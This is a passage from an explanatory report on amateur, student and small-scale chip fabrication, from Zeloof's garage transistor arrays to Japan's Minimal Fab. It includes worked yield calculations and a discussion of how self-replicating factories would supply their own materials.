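1. One mask opens windows in the polysilicon where the sources and drains will be.
2. Liquid dopant and a furnace turn the exposed silicon n-type, while the polysilicon protects everything else.
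3. An extra mask, which the standard process doesn't need, removes the polysilicon that isn't part of a gate.
4. A layer of photoresist, baked hard, insulates the surface.
5. The last masks open the contact holes and shape the aluminium.

The source and drain still end at the edge of the gate, so Zeloof kept the main benefit of a self-aligned process without an ion implanter. The process makes only n-channel transistors, but he wants to adapt it to make CMOS too. He has also proposed depositing amorphous silicon, which has no regular crystal structure, and turning it into polysilicon with a laser, so that he would no longer need coated wafers.

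### 100 transistors or 1,200

The Z2 has 100 transistors, but many reports give the count for a single chip as 1,200, including Tom's Hardware's *DIY Silicon* (2021) and a *Wired* profile quoted in a blog post from Cadence, a chip-design software company. TechSpot's *This college student made his own processor in a home garage* gives the right count but calls the chip a processor in its headline.

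The larger number is the total for twelve chips. *Etching PCBs Sam Zeloof Steps It Up a Notch*, an article on the electronics site Hackster, explains that the mask for the Z2 repeats the same 100-transistor pattern twelve times. Zeloof's own page added to the confusion because it is titled "Homemade 1000+ transistor array chip" and compares the 4004's 2,200 transistors with the 1,200 he had made on one piece of silicon.

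The Z2 is a ten-by-ten grid of transistors. None of them controls another, so the chip isn't a processor of any size. The transistors in each row are joined end to end, and those in each column share a gate connection. To measure one transistor, Zeloof can switch on the other nine in its row and vary the voltage on that transistor's gate. The arrangement resembles flash memory, but he chose it to save space, because if every transistor had its own three metal pads, the pads would be too small for his probes. Even so, the 2.4 mm² chip has only about 42 transistors per mm², compared with about 190 on the 4004.

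*Monolithic parallel processor, phase 1A* describes an early CMOS chip that fitted a four-bit processor into 800 transistors, with connections for joining several chips to handle longer numbers. So 1,200 transistors would have been enough for a simple processor, if they had all worked and been connected to form one.

Zeloof reports 15 chips. At least one works completely, and at least two have about 80% of their transistors working. Hackaday reports twelve chips, which would be one full set from the mask. Zeloof warns that his counts aren't proper yield figures, because testing each chip by hand is tedious and he hadn't finished.

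### The Hacker Fab and its copies

Zeloof and others founded the Hacker Fab at Carnegie Mellon University in 2023 to turn one person's garage process into something any university could copy. It publishes its tool designs and process records. Hacker Fab's *HackerFab the opensource semiconductor fab* (2025), a set of slides about the early laboratory, lists a cost of $70,000, an area of 600 square feet (56 m²), 4.5 kilowatts of power and 12 people. Much of the labour came from a course in which students from first-years to doctoral candidates made transistors and built new tools. According to the slides, a class of 30 doing four hours of homework a week for 14 weeks could contribute 1,680 hours a semester.

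The students have made hundreds of devices with their $3,000 projector. Gonzalez and colleagues show n-channel transistors with gates as short as 5 µm, half the length of the Z2's gates, and current–voltage curves from finished devices. They call the process reliable but give no figures for how many transistors work or how much they vary. The devices shown are separate transistors with large metal pads. They plan to make CMOS but have not yet done so.

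Gonzalez and colleagues report successful copies of the projector at the University of Waterloo in Canada and the University of California, Irvine, but not of the whole process. A group can build the projector from a parts list, but to make a transistor it also needs a furnace, a source of metal and enough practice with dopants and acids.

Three undergraduates at IIT Bombay, an engineering university in India, spent ten months building their own tools and were close to making their first complete NMOS transistor, according to Backlist's *IIT Bombay undergrads are building a semiconductor fab from scratch*. Backlist is a news aggregator, so this is weak evidence, but the timescale is believable. Free designs save a new group from inventing the tools, but building them and getting each step to work apparently still takes most of a year, even for a single transistor.

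### Memory cells from a garden shed

The most complex home-made device of 2026 is probably a memory array by the YouTuber Dr. Semiconductor. Hackaday's *Making RAM At Home In Your Own Semiconductor Fab* (2026) describes a five-by-four grid of cells that stores 20 bits. The cells are DRAM, the type of memory that computers use for data they are working on. Each cell has a capacitor, which holds a charge to represent a 1, and a transistor, which connects the capacitor to a shared wire for reading or writing.

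Dr. Semiconductor made the array with much the same methods as Zeloof: ultraviolet light through a mask, chemical etching and a spun-on dopant. The main difference is that he worked in a garden shed he had turned into a Class 100 cleanroom, which allows no more than 100 particles of 0.5 µm or larger per cubic foot of air. SlashGear's *This YouTuber Made Computer RAM At Home* describes this step alone as close to impossible for most people.

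The capacitors leak, and in DRAM that sets how often a controller has to read and rewrite every cell. Tom's Hardware's *Enthusiast builds his own RAM in garden shed cleanroom* gives their capacitance as 12 picofarads, around a thousand times that of a cell in a commercial chip. If such a cell lost charge at the rate of one of Zeloof's transistors, its voltage would fall by 1 V in

(12 × 10⁻¹² F × 1 V) / (932 × 10⁻¹² A) ≈ 13 milliseconds

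Commercial DRAM typically goes 64 milliseconds between refreshes. A controller could easily refresh 20 cells more often than that, but large capacitors take up silicon, and a useful memory needs thousands of cells.

Dr. Semiconductor plans to make a much larger array and wants to connect it to a PC. He hasn't decided whether to make the control logic in the shed too. The logic would be harder to make than the memory, because memory repeats one simple cell and can include spare rows to replace faulty ones. According to Hackaday, there is room to push home fabrication to the processes of the 1990s and beyond. This looks optimistic, since those processes had features below 1 µm and relied on ion implanters and plasma etchers.

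In August 2026 he followed the memory with a home-made LED that glows blue-purple between two probes. Beckendorf (2026) says in *Making LEDs In The Home Fab* that most amateur semiconductor projects are more demonstrations than workable chips, and the record so far supports that. Zeloof's amplifier is one of the few projects that someone has put to use.

### Minimal Fab's half-inch wafers

The Japanese line, called Minimal Fab, is a complete industrial process at small scale. Shiro Hara of AIST, a Japanese government research institute, led its development. *Minimal Fab with a Complete Isolation between Man and Product* (Hara, Khumpuang and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. Every tool is 294 mm wide, 450 mm deep and 1,440 mm high, and processes one wafer at a time. The wafers are half an inch (about 12.5 mm) across, so each has an area of 1.2 cm² and may hold only a chip or two. The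 exposure tool draws the pattern without a mask.

Hara argues that such small wafers suit customers who need only a few chips. In Nanoindustry, a Russian trade journal, Hara estimates that the smallest batch worth producing has grown from about 10,000 devices to 100,000 in a modern large fab. Such a fab has little reason to take an order for 500 sensors of an unusual design. A fab that uses tiny wafers and no masks can make batches as small as one.

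#### Clean tools instead of a clean room

Minimal Fab does without a cleanroom. Each wafer travels between tools in a small sealed container that opens only into a clean space inside the next tool. Operators can work in ordinary clothes in an ordinary room because the room's air never reaches the wafer. A conventional fab filters the air of a whole hall, largely because the people in it shed skin and fibres. Large modern fabs also carry their wafers in sealed pods, but they keep the cleanroom.

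Most of the saving comes from having less air to clean. An entire Minimal Fab tool takes up about 0.19 m³, only part of which is clean space, while a room the size of the Carnegie Mellon laboratory holds around 140 m³. The smaller space is also easier to keep clean because nobody walks through it.

Local cleanliness keeps out dust from the room, but not flakes of metal or film that come loose inside a tool, or sodium in the chemicals. The seals and the mechanism that passes the wafer through them also have to work every time. Zeloof's coated wafers are a much cheaper version of the same idea, since the polysilicon protected the gate oxide from contamination in the garage. But the coating protects only that one layer, which a factory has to make first.

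#### The circuits

The best-documented Minimal Fab chip is a CMOS circuit from 2019 with two layers of aluminium wiring. Engineers at JAXA, the Japanese space agency, designed the circuit, which has around 1,000 transistors, and made it on AIST's line, according to JAXA's *Succeeded in Prototyping Integrated Circuits (ICs) with a Small-Volume Production System* (2019). AIST's process avoids the wells that CMOS normally needs by using silicon-on-insulator wafers, in which the transistors sit in a thin film of silicon on top of a layer of oxide. The film can be cut into separate islands, each doped as its transistor requires, but the fab has to buy a more complicated wafer.

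The chip contains a four-bit shift register and an input–output circuit. In JAXA's test, data came out of the register four clock cycles after it went in, as it should. A CMOS storage cell of this type takes 20 or 30 transistors, so the register should need only about 100 of the chip's 1,000, and most of the rest must be in the input–output circuit. General Microelectronics' 1964 shift register stored 20 bits with 120 transistors, although it used a simpler storage cell. The JAXA chip is good evidence that the line can make CMOS transistors in quantity and connect them, but weaker evidence that it can make 1,000 that all depend on one another.

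JAXA and AIST also emphasise that a JAXA circuit designer with no special training in chipmaking ran the tools. This was possible because AIST had stored the recipe for every step in the line's computers. As the system's developers, they had reason to present it as easy to use. But if software really holds all the settings, the line relies much less on the unwritten knowledge that Lee thought would be so hard to recover in a large fab, though repairing the tools may still require it.

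*Fabrication of minimal Open PDK and Application to OPamp*, a 2024 conference presentation by Hamamoto, Ura and colleagues, reports that the line's users had verified an integrated circuit at the level of 1,000 gates. If "gate" means a logic gate, as it usually does, a CMOS circuit with 1,000 two-input gates has about 4,000 transistors, well above the 4004's 2,300. If it means the gate of a transistor, the transistor count is no higher than JAXA's.

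Hamamoto and colleagues describe the line as having reached the "prototype fab stage". They had also made ring oscillators and amplifiers, and had released a free design kit, a set of files describing what the process can make and how its transistors behave. Their remaining goals were more accurate transistors and a more robust process. Designers of large circuits need both because they have to trust that every transistor will behave as described.

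#### What it costs

SemiMedia's *Mini Fab brings new options to semiconductor production* (2020) gives a starting price of $5.8 million, compared with up to $10 billion for one of TSMC's largest fabs. *Minimal Fab Solution*, a page from Yokogawa, which sells the equipment, puts the cost at about a thousandth of a traditional fab's. But Yokogawa gives the traditional cost as tens of billions of yen. A thousandth of that is a few hundred thousand dollars at most, which might buy a few tools but not the line SemiMedia describes. The ratio makes sense only for the very largest fabs.

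A low purchase price doesn't make the chips cheap. TSMC's $10 billion fab can process more than 100,000 wafers of 300 mm a month, or about 71 million cm² of silicon. That comes to about $140 of investment for each square centimetre of monthly capacity. To match it, a $5.8 million line would have to produce about 41,000 cm² a month:

41,000 cm² / 1.23 cm² per wafer ≈ 33,000 wafers a month, or one every 78 seconds

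The organisation that promotes Minimal Fab allows 15 to 20 minutes to take one wafer through coating, exposure and development in a public demonstration. That includes time for the audience to watch, but a complete chip needs the cycle several times, with etching, doping and furnace steps in between, so the line almost certainly costs far more per unit of silicon than a large fab. Its transistors are also much bigger. Yokogawa's *Semiconductor Tools for Prototyping and Small-Volume Production* markets the line for those two uses, where the number of chips hardly matters.

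#### From production to teaching

Yokogawa launched Minimal Fab for companies that make sensors for internet-connected devices. More recent news is mostly about education. In October 2024, Shen reported in *Japan restarts minimal fabs to train semiconductor talent* that the Japanese government was reviving the half-inch technology to train workers for its chip industry.

The latest version, mobileFab, fits in a truck. *Japan puts chipmaking labs inside trucks with mobileFab* (Ferreira, 2026) connects the project to Japan's shortage of semiconductor engineers. The mobileFab container holds three tools, which coat a wafer with photoresist, project a pattern onto it and develop the pattern. According to GeekRadar's *Japan’s mobileFab puts a chipmaking lesson on a truck* (2026), AIST can make the transistors beforehand at its site in Tokyo, so that students only add the wiring that connects them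 and test the circuit. A college programme in Kumamoto already works this way. The organisers plan to show the container at a trade fair in Tokyo from December 9, 2026, and to start touring with it around April 2027.

Sending out wafers with finished transistors is a sensible way to teach circuit design, and chipmakers have long sold prefabricated gate arrays on the same principle. But because the transistors are already made, the truck demonstrates only the easiest part of the process. Minimal Fab seems to have produced no larger circuit since the one from 2024.

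### Inchfab and Fab2

Inchfab, a Californian company founded by two MIT engineers, has shrunk plasma etchers and deposition tools to handle wafers an inch or two across. It has concentrated on sensors, fluid channels and tiny mechanical parts, which may need only a few etched layers. Its tools are also relevant to chips, because a workshop needs plasma etching to make features of around 1 µm. But a device made of channels or springs can tolerate faults that would ruin a processor, so Inchfab's products are weak evidence of how large a digital circuit such a fab could make.

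Fab2 has a much larger ambition. Its name refers to a "fab fab", a factory that would make small fabs. Zeloof and Jim Keller, a well-known processor designer, founded the company as Atomic Semi in 2022. *Jim Keller startup Fab2 targets small-fab mass production* (Chang, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the company had changed its name and moved its headquarters to Austin, Texas. According to Tom's Hardware, Fab2 says it designs and builds every tool itself, including the pumps, valves, gas lines and vacuum chambers.

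The fabs are meant to process pieces of silicon much smaller than a wafer and to produce a prototype within hours. They draw the pattern with an electron beam. Zeloof had tried this in the garage by connecting a computer to an electron microscope. His 12-bit electronics could steer the beam to 4,096 positions in each direction, so in a field 1 mm wide each step would be about 0.24 µm. He thought the system needed at least 18 bits, which would reduce the step to about 4 nm. He also had trouble switching the beam off completely between shapes. A company can buy or design better electronics, but the time needed to write each layer is a more basic limit.

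There appears to be no public description of a chip Fab2 has made or a complete fab it has delivered. Its visible progress is in funding, staff and buildings. It reportedly raised $15 million in 2023, enough to buy about two and a half Minimal Fab lines at the 2020 price, in a round led by OpenAI's start-up fund. It had around 84 employees in May 2026. It has a 120,000-square-foot building in Austin, a 30,000-square-foot one in Lockhart, Texas, for the fab factory, and its original 25,000-square-foot workshop in San Francisco. The roughly 300 nm features from Zeloof's garage, which Tom's Hardware cites as proof of the concept, were lines in photoresist, and a working circuit requires much more.

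### How close anyone has come to a processor

The table lists the largest device from each project and what its developers want to do next.

| Project | Largest device reported | Reported cost | Still a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ellsworth, about 2010 | Logic gates wired by hand | Hobby and household equipment | – |
| Zeloof's Z1, 2018 | Amplifier chip with 6 transistors | About $1,000 for the electron microscope | – |
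| Zeloof's Z2, 2021 | Test array of 100 transistors | $45 for 25 coated wafers | Digital circuits, CMOS, home-made polysilicon |
| Hacker Fab, from 2023 | Separate transistors with 5 µm gates | $70,000 for the early laboratory | CMOS, automatic alignment of large circuits |
| Dr. Semiconductor, 2026 | 20 memory cells | – | Larger memory connected to a PC |
| Minimal Fab, 2019–2024 | CMOS circuit of 1,000 transistors, possibly 4,000 | From $5.8 million | Travelling laboratories from 2027 |
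| Fab2, from 2022 | None made public | $15 million raised | Mass production of small fabs |

An individual can design a processor and have it made. *You Can Make A Microprocessor That’s All Your Own* (List, 2026) describes one by the YouTuber Breaking Taps, which has its own memory and peripherals and runs simple programs on a breadboard. A commercial foundry made the chip on a 180 nm process, and Breaking Taps ordered it through wafer.space, which combines many customers' designs into one order. wafer.space advertises 1,000 copies of a small chip for $2,000 (*Budget silicon manufacturing*). Hobbyists who only want a processor have little reason to fabricate one themselves when a chip costs $2, which may be part of why nobody has. In a summary of *Improvised Electronics, Part 2* (Maddison, 2026), the October 2026 issue of the magazine *Silicon Chip* puts the limit of home fabrication at "even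 simple integrated circuits".

Minimal Fab is the closest to making a processor. If its 1,000-gate circuit really had about 4,000 transistors, the line can make chips with more transistors than the Intel 4004, and anyone with the free design kit could lay out a small processor for it.

The home and student fabs are further away, but they could spread a processor over many chips, as the Apollo engineers did. A three-input NOR gate takes four transistors in NMOS, so a chip with as many transistors as the Z2 could hold 25 gates, and 200 chips would hold the Apollo computer's 5,000. Those 25 gates have 100 inputs and outputs, but the package Zeloof used has only 24 pins, so many of the connections would have to be made on the chip. If every gate needed its own pins, the package would have room for only five gates, and the computer would need 1,000 chips. Either way, nearly every transistor on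 every chip would have to work, and Zeloof was sure of only one such chip out of 15.

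## How large a circuit can be before it fails

A process that makes 97 good transistors out of every 100 is fine for simple amplifiers, since the maker can throw the bad ones away. But a processor needs nearly all its transistors to work on the same piece of silicon, and the odds of that fall very quickly as the circuit grows. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Intel co-founder Gordon Moore (1995) recalled that in 1962 the cost per component was lowest in circuits of about ten components. It rose sharply in larger circuits because yields collapsed.

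### Two formulas for yield

Suppose each transistor works with probability p, whatever happens to its neighbours. A chip with N transistors then works with probability

yield = p^N

If each transistor has a probability p = 0.99 of working, a circuit of ten transistors has a 90% chance of working and one of 100 has a 37% chance. A circuit of 1,000 has a chance of about 1 in 23,000.

The other basic formula counts faults by area:

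yield = exp(−A × D)

A is the area of the die in square centimetres, and D is the defect density, the average number of faults per square centimetre that stop a chip from working. A × D is the average number of such faults on a die, and the exponential is the chance that a die has none. With an average of one fault per die, 37% of dies work.

The formulas nearly agree when failures are rare, but they apply to different kinds of faults. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Yield Modeling* (2008) distinguishes random failures of single elements, such as one bad contact, from failures that depend on area, such as those caused by dust. Packing the same transistors more tightly doesn't prevent bad contacts, but it makes the circuit smaller, so dust is less likely to land on it. In an example from LibreTexts' *Yield*, six defects on a wafer leave 15 of 21 chips working. If the designer makes every dimension 30%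 smaller, the same six defects leave 40 of 46 working.

That example overstates the benefit of shrinking features, because smaller features are also vulnerable to smaller specks, which are more common. Engineers often assume that the number of defects of a given size is inversely proportional to the cube of that size. On that assumption, halving every dimension quarters the area of the die but quadruples the density of specks large enough to matter, so the yield stays the same unless the fab gets cleaner. Features of 10 µm can survive many particles that would ruin a modern chip.

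Neither formula accounts for a mistake that spoils a whole wafer, like the skipped step that ruined the first 4004s. Engineers account for such mistakes by multiplying the result by a separate factor. A circuit can also fail even though all its transistors switch, if some switch too slowly or at the wrong voltage.

### What the garage array implies

Zeloof made 15 copies of the Z2, the array of 100 transistors, and knew of one that worked completely. If the true yield is one in 15,

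p = (1/15)^(1/100) ≈ 0.973

so about 27 transistors in every 1,000 fail. A processor with 2,300 transistors, like the Intel 4004, has 23 times as many as the Z2. Its yield would be (1/15)^23, or about one in 10²⁷. A 50% yield at that size requires p to be 0.9997, which means about 3 failures per 10,000 transistors, or 90 times fewer than the array had.

The sample is so small that one success in 15 is compatible with a true yield anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%, which puts p between 0.94 and 0.99. Zeloof had not finished testing, so more than one of the 15 chips may have worked. Hackaday's count of twelve chips gives p = 0.975. Even if only three chips had been tested and one of them was perfect, the processor would work about once in 94 billion tries.

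The area formula gives a less discouraging estimate. A yield of one in 15 means an average of 2.7 faults per chip, or about 113 per square centimetre on a 2.4 mm² die. The Z2's transistors are widely spaced, but if Zeloof could pack 2,300 into 12 mm² as Intel did, and every fault came from something like dust, each die would average 13.5 faults and about one in 760,000 would work.

### Why clustered faults do less harm

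Both calculations assume that faults occur independently, but the two Z2s with about 80% of their transistors working suggest that they don't. At 27 failures per 1,000, a chip with 20 bad transistors should be very rare. The perfect chip and these two together had about 260 working transistors out of 300. If transistors failed independently at that rate, fewer than one chip in a million would be perfect.

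Some chips were evidently much better than others. The array's wiring may exaggerate the difference, because a transistor that never turns on blocks the test current for the other nine in its row.

Defects normally cluster in industrial chipmaking too. *Integrated circuit yield*, from the engineering society IEEE, attributes this to particles from equipment, upsets in the process and trouble near the edge of the wafer. Clustering raises the yield because more of the defects land on chips that have already failed. An example in *Economics*, a UMBC university lecture on chip testing, shows 12 of 22 chips working when the defects are scattered and 17 when they are clustered.

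The usual correction is the negative binomial formula:

yield = (1 + A × D / α)^(−α)

A small α means that faults cluster strongly, and with a very large α the result is close to that of the exponential formula. MIT OpenCourseWare gives 1.5 to 2 as typical for memories and microprocessors. With an α of 2 and an average of one fault per chip, the yield is 44% instead of 37%. The correction matters much more for bad processes. With the same α and an average of ten faults per chip, the exponential formula gives one working chip in 22,000 and the clustered formula gives one in 36.

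With an α of 2, the chance of a working processor estimated from the Z2 results rises from one in 10²⁷ to about one in 4,500. The second figure is not very reliable, because it uses a value of α from commercial fabs and assumes that the garage's wafers have some clean patches as large as a whole processor. The Z2 results are good evidence that a garage processor would rarely work, but they aren't enough to estimate how often it would.

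*Exploiting defect clustering for yield and reliability prediction* used data on 77,000 IBM microprocessors and found that chips which passed their tests were more likely to fail early in use if they came from parts of the wafer with many bad chips. In a fab with a 7% yield, nearly every good chip has bad neighbours.

### How clean the fabs of the 1970s were

In *Notes on Moore's Law*, Hoff (2016) describes the yield curves that Moore showed him at Intel in 1968. In his example, a two-inch wafer has room for 200 chips, of which 10% work. Doubling the area of the chip leaves room for fewer than 100 and cuts the yield to about 1%, so the wafer gives one good chip instead of 20. Hoff's group used these curves to plan the 4004, aiming for roughly 2,000 transistors because a more complex chip might have cost too much to make.

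Two hundred chips on a two-inch wafer can't be larger than about 0.1 cm² each, so a 10% yield implies at least 23 defects per square centimetre. Hoff chose round numbers to explain a principle, so the result is only a rough guide to the defect density at Intel's fab.

A better figure comes from Motorola's 6800 processor of the mid-1970s. EmbeddedRelated, an engineering website, quotes Wikipedia's estimate that a three-inch wafer held about 140 of these 29 mm² chips and that perhaps 20% worked, which implies 5.5 defects per square centimetre. Yields had been lower earlier, when Motorola's head of process engineering reportedly refused to shave until a wafer gave ten good chips. Fewer than ten good chips out of 140 implies more than 9 defects per square centimetre.

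Shulaker and Park's slides for Stanford's teaching process give a target yield above 99.9999%. The slides don't define yield, but the figure makes sense only as the share of individual transistors that work. This target is for a laboratory with industrial equipment, and the slides give no measured yield to compare with it.

The table converts each figure to a common basis, assuming the 4004's density of about 190 transistors per mm² for the two commercial fabs.

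| Process | Failures per 10,000 transistors | Yield at 100 transistors | Yield at 2,300 transistors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z2, if one in 15 works | 270 | 7% | one in 10²⁷, or one in 4,500 with clustering |
| Intel, from Hoff's example | at least 12 | at most 89% | at most 7% |
| Motorola 6800 | 3 | 97% | 51% |
| Stanford's target | 0.01 | 99.99% | 99.8% |

Motorola's process, which could make a working 4004 half the time, was an ordinary commercial one, and the company considered its yields a problem. The garage process has about 20 times as many faults per unit area. Moore (1975) argued in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics* that such defects are not fundamental and that fabs could keep reducing them for as long as it paid to do so.

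Some of the remedies were inexpensive. MOS Technology got much better yields on its 6502 than Motorola did on its rival chip. EmbeddedRelated gives three reasons: MOS used projection printing, which kept the mask off the wafer; it retouched the masks by hand to remove spots; and it left generous spacing between features. A small fab with a projector already has the first, and needs only patience for the retouching and some extra silicon for the spacing.

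### Discarding, sparing and rewiring

The simplest answer to low yield is to make more chips and throw most of them away. If one chip in 15 works, the wasted silicon costs little, since Zeloof's coated wafers cost $1.80 each and have room for about 13,000 chips the size of the Z2. Labour is a bigger expense, because finding one good chip means testing 1,500 transistors. Hacker Fab's projector would also need about half an hour to print four layers on 15 such chips.

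Discarding faulty chips stops being practical for a whole processor. At the Z2's spacing, if one chip in 4,500 worked, the same projector would have to run for five months to print the patterns for one good chip.

Defects are easier to work around in memory because a designer can add spare rows. In a memory of 1,024 cells arranged in 32 rows, if one cell in 1,000 fails, all 32 rows work on only 36% of chips. With two extra rows, 91% of chips are usable, because a chip can have up to two bad rows among the 34. This requires 6% more cells, a full test of every row, and some way to record which rows to skip. Spares were an established topic in the industry by the early 1980s, when the market research firm Dataquest (1983) gave redundancy its own section in its guide to the chip business.

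Spare rows work badly at the garage's failure rate. With 27 bad cells in every 1,000, only 42% of rows work, so the memory needs about 90 rows to reach the same 91%. Spare rows also don't help when the fault is in the circuits that select a row.

Logic is less repetitive, but a fab can lay it out as a regular array of identical gates, test each gate, and then add a final layer of metal that connects only the good ones. A maskless projector suits this method because it can print different wiring on every chip. But testing a gate with probes requires a metal pad for each input and output. A gate with three inputs and an output takes up about 21,000 µm² at the 4004's density, and its four pads, each 100 µm square, add 40,000 µm². The pads would make the array nearly three times as large, and the final wiring would need another layer of insulation and metal, which can have its own faults.

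### A processor made from tested chips

The remaining option is to make small chips, keep the ones that work and wire them together on a circuit board. Engineers built computers this way for years before single-chip processors existed. The minicomputers that MOS Technology used to prepare its masks were boards full of chips that each held only a few gates or registers.

A processor with 2,300 transistors would need at least 23 chips of 100 transistors each. Some transistors would go unused, because the designer has to divide the circuit so that each chip's connections fit its package. Suppose the design takes 30 chips in 24-pin packages, with two pins for power, 14 for inputs and eight for outputs. If one chip in 15 works, the fab has to make about 450 to get 30 good ones. If every gate needed its own pins, as in the worst case for the Apollo computer, the processor would need about 115 packages.

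The board slows the processor down. A board trace with its package pins might have a capacitance of 20 picofarads (pF), compared with about 1 pF for a wire on a chip. The Z2's transistor gates add less than 0.9 pF each, so nearly all of the extra load is wiring. A 0.1 milliamp NMOS load that raises an on-chip wire in 50 nanoseconds therefore takes 1 microsecond to raise the board trace.

The designer can make the outputs stronger, but stronger outputs draw more current whenever they are low. The table assumes 575 gates, 240 of which drive wires on the board, and a longest path of ten gates that crosses between chips four times.

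| Design | Delay along the longest path | Idle power |
|---|---|---|
| One chip | 0.5 µs | 0.14 W |
| 30 chips, ordinary outputs | 4.3 µs | 0.14 W |
| 30 chips, outputs 5 times as strong | 1.1 µs | 0.38 W |
| 30 chips, outputs 20 times as strong | 0.5 µs | 1.3 W |

The middle option looks best. It runs at half the speed of a single chip and uses nearly three times the power. Matching the single chip's speed requires nine times the power and transistors 20 times as wide, which would use more silicon than the rest of the chip's logic. A CMOS version would avoid the idle current. At 1 MHz, with a tenth of its gates switching in each cycle, it would use about 13 milliwatts, which is also about nine times as much as a single chip.

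Assembly is the larger burden. Moore recalls that when Fairchild's engineers made their first integrated circuits, they did not think they could attach even eight wires to a chip with a reasonable yield. Each of these packages needs 24 wires. If 99% of bonds succeed, 79% of packaged chips work, so the fab has to package about 38 good chips to end up with 30. Making those 912 bonds takes nearly four hours at 15 seconds each. Gluing the wires by hand at two minutes each would take 30 hours.

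The board then needs 720 soldered joints. If 99.9% of them are sound, only 49% of boards work at the first attempt, but a technician can find a bad joint and redo it, which is impossible with a bad transistor inside a chip. Faults cluster on boards too. Tegethoff and Chen report that predictions which ignored this clustering had underestimated the yield of assembled boards by up to a factor of ten.

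Thirty chips can fit in a small space. Noyce's *Integrated circuits in military equipment* describes how Fairchild fitted a complete adder into a one-inch cube by mounting bare chips, 16 to a board, and stacking the boards on vertical pins. Two such boards would hold the whole processor, but each board had six layers, four of them just to distribute power, so a small fab would have to take on a second difficult manufacturing process.

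A hundred transistors per chip is also not the best size. The next table shows the results for different sizes at the garage's failure rate. It leaves out unused transistors and packaging losses.

| Transistors per chip | Good chips needed | Chips made for each good one | Transistors made in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 230 | 1.3 | 3,000 |
| 25 | 92 | 2 | 4,500 |
| 50 | 46 | 4 | 8,900 |
| 100 | 23 | 15 | 35,000 |
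| 200 | 12 | 225 | 520,000 |

Going from 100 transistors per chip to 50 doubles the number of packages but cuts the silicon needed to a quarter. Below 50, the silicon savings are small and the wiring keeps growing, which is why Hoff warns that packages can dominate the cost of a system with many small chips. A cleaner process favours larger chips. At 3 failures per 1,000 transistors, a ninth of the garage's rate, 22% of 500-transistor chips would work, and five working chips would be enough for the processor.

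## What the fab must be supplied with, and whether it can make its own tools

A fab that wires a processor together from small tested chips still needs a supply of silicon, chemicals and instruments. Zeloof bought wafers that a factory had already coated, and Hacker Fab's projector depends on the mirror chip from a commercial projector kit. Machines that ran an economy without people would have to make these things themselves or find a process that doesn't need them.

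### Closure and vitamin parts

In the summer of 1980, a team working for NASA designed a factory that would copy itself on the Moon. A 100-ton "seed" would land, mine the soil around it and make another 100 tons of its own machinery every year. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes closure as such a factory's ability to provide all the materials, parts and assembly methods it needs to operate.

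Freitas and Zachary (1981) divide closure into matter, energy and information. A factory that made every part of itself but took its instructions from operators on Earth would lack information closure. For each part, they ask whether the factory can make it at all, make enough of it, and make it fast enough.

Tools are made of parts too, so the list of parts can keep growing. Freitas and Zachary point out that it ends only if each part calls for fewer than one new kind of part on average. If that average is r, a machine with N kinds of part needs a factory that can make

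N + rN + r²N + … = N / (1 − r)

kinds in all. A machine with 1,000 kinds of part leads to 2,000 if r is 0.5, and to 10,000 if r is 0.9. Chips push r up because they need quartz tubes, vacuum pumps and fine lenses that few other parts require. The human economy evidently has closure, since it makes all its own machines, but Freitas and Zachary say that nobody knows how small a self-sufficient "machine economy" could be.

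They also calculated how much soil the factory would have to process for each kilogram of product. A factory built from 18 chemical elements needed 45 kg, and one that used all 84 elements common in US industry needed 2,984 kg. In both cases, 14 kg or less would supply more than 90% of the product's mass. Most of the soil was needed for the last few percent, so they suggested that shipping those materials from Earth might be cheaper.

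Engineers use the term "vitamin parts" for parts that a factory must import because it can't make them itself. Earlier studies of manufacturing in space found that a factory could make 90% to 96% of what it needed. The remaining 4% to 10% might include items that are light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments.

According to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004), the NASA team aimed for 100% closure of materials and parts, including chips made on site. The team allotted the chip plant 7,000 kg, or 7% of the seed's mass, and about 20 kilowatts of the seed's 1.7 megawatts of power.

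These figures are weak evidence that the plan would work. Freitas and Gilbreath credit them to a personal communication, and 20 kW is little more than four times what Hacker Fab's early laboratory used. The output also looks demanding. Freitas and Zachary estimated that each seed needed 272 gigabits of memory. The largest memory chips on sale in 1980 held 64 kilobits, so storing it all on chips would take about 4 million working chips a year, or 11,000 a day. Magnetic tape could hold much of the data, but the factory would then have to make tape drives.

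The team's list of materials is more convincing. The team started with the elements the factory needed, added the chemicals needed to extract them, then added whatever was needed to produce those, and so on until nothing was missing. The final list had 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 further process chemicals, and the team knew of no significant omissions. It covers most of what Zeloof used for the Z2, including hydrofluoric, phosphoric and nitric acids, but not photoresist, alcohol or acetone. Unless the chip plant could pattern its wafers without resist, the factory would have lacked materials it needed for lithography.

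### What a small fab buys

The table lists the main things a small fab buys and the simplest substitutes for them, assuming 10 µm features and human workers.

| Group | Bought item | Needed? | Simplest substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumables | Polished silicon wafers | Yes | None; the fab would have to purify silicon, grow a crystal and slice it |
| | Factory-made gate oxide and polysilicon | No | Metal-gate process |
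| | Photoresist | In some form | Poly(vinyl cinnamate), a plastic resist from the 1950s |
| | Dopant | Yes | Phosphoric or boric acid |
| | Hydrofluoric acid | Yes | Home production from the mineral fluorite and sulphuric acid |
| | Aluminium | Yes | None as simple |
| Equipment | Quartz furnace tube | Yes | None as clean |
| | Vacuum pump and gauge | Yes, to deposit metal | Oil-vapour pump with a mechanical pump behind it |
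| | Lenses | Yes, for the microscope and for making masks | Hand-ground glass |
| Electronics | Micromirror chip | No | Hand-cut mask |
| | Microcontroller and position encoders | No | Screws turned by hand |
| | Camera | No | Microscope eyepiece |
| | PC | No | Drawing board, clock and analogue controllers |

The wafer probably has the longest supply chain of the consumables, because it must be so pure. A lightly doped wafer has about one boron atom for every 50 million silicon atoms, and accidental dopants have to be much rarer than that. In zone refining, a heater moves a narrow molten band along a silicon rod and sweeps impurities towards one end. The NASA team thought this could leave as little as one impurity atom per billion, a twentieth of the boron concentration. That would be pure enough, but the team had not studied the process thoroughly.

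A hobbyist can avoid the problem with a small stockpile. Zeloof calls a box of 25 wafers, each 200 mm across, "essentially a lifetime supply", but a growing economy would use it up very quickly.

### Home-made photoresist

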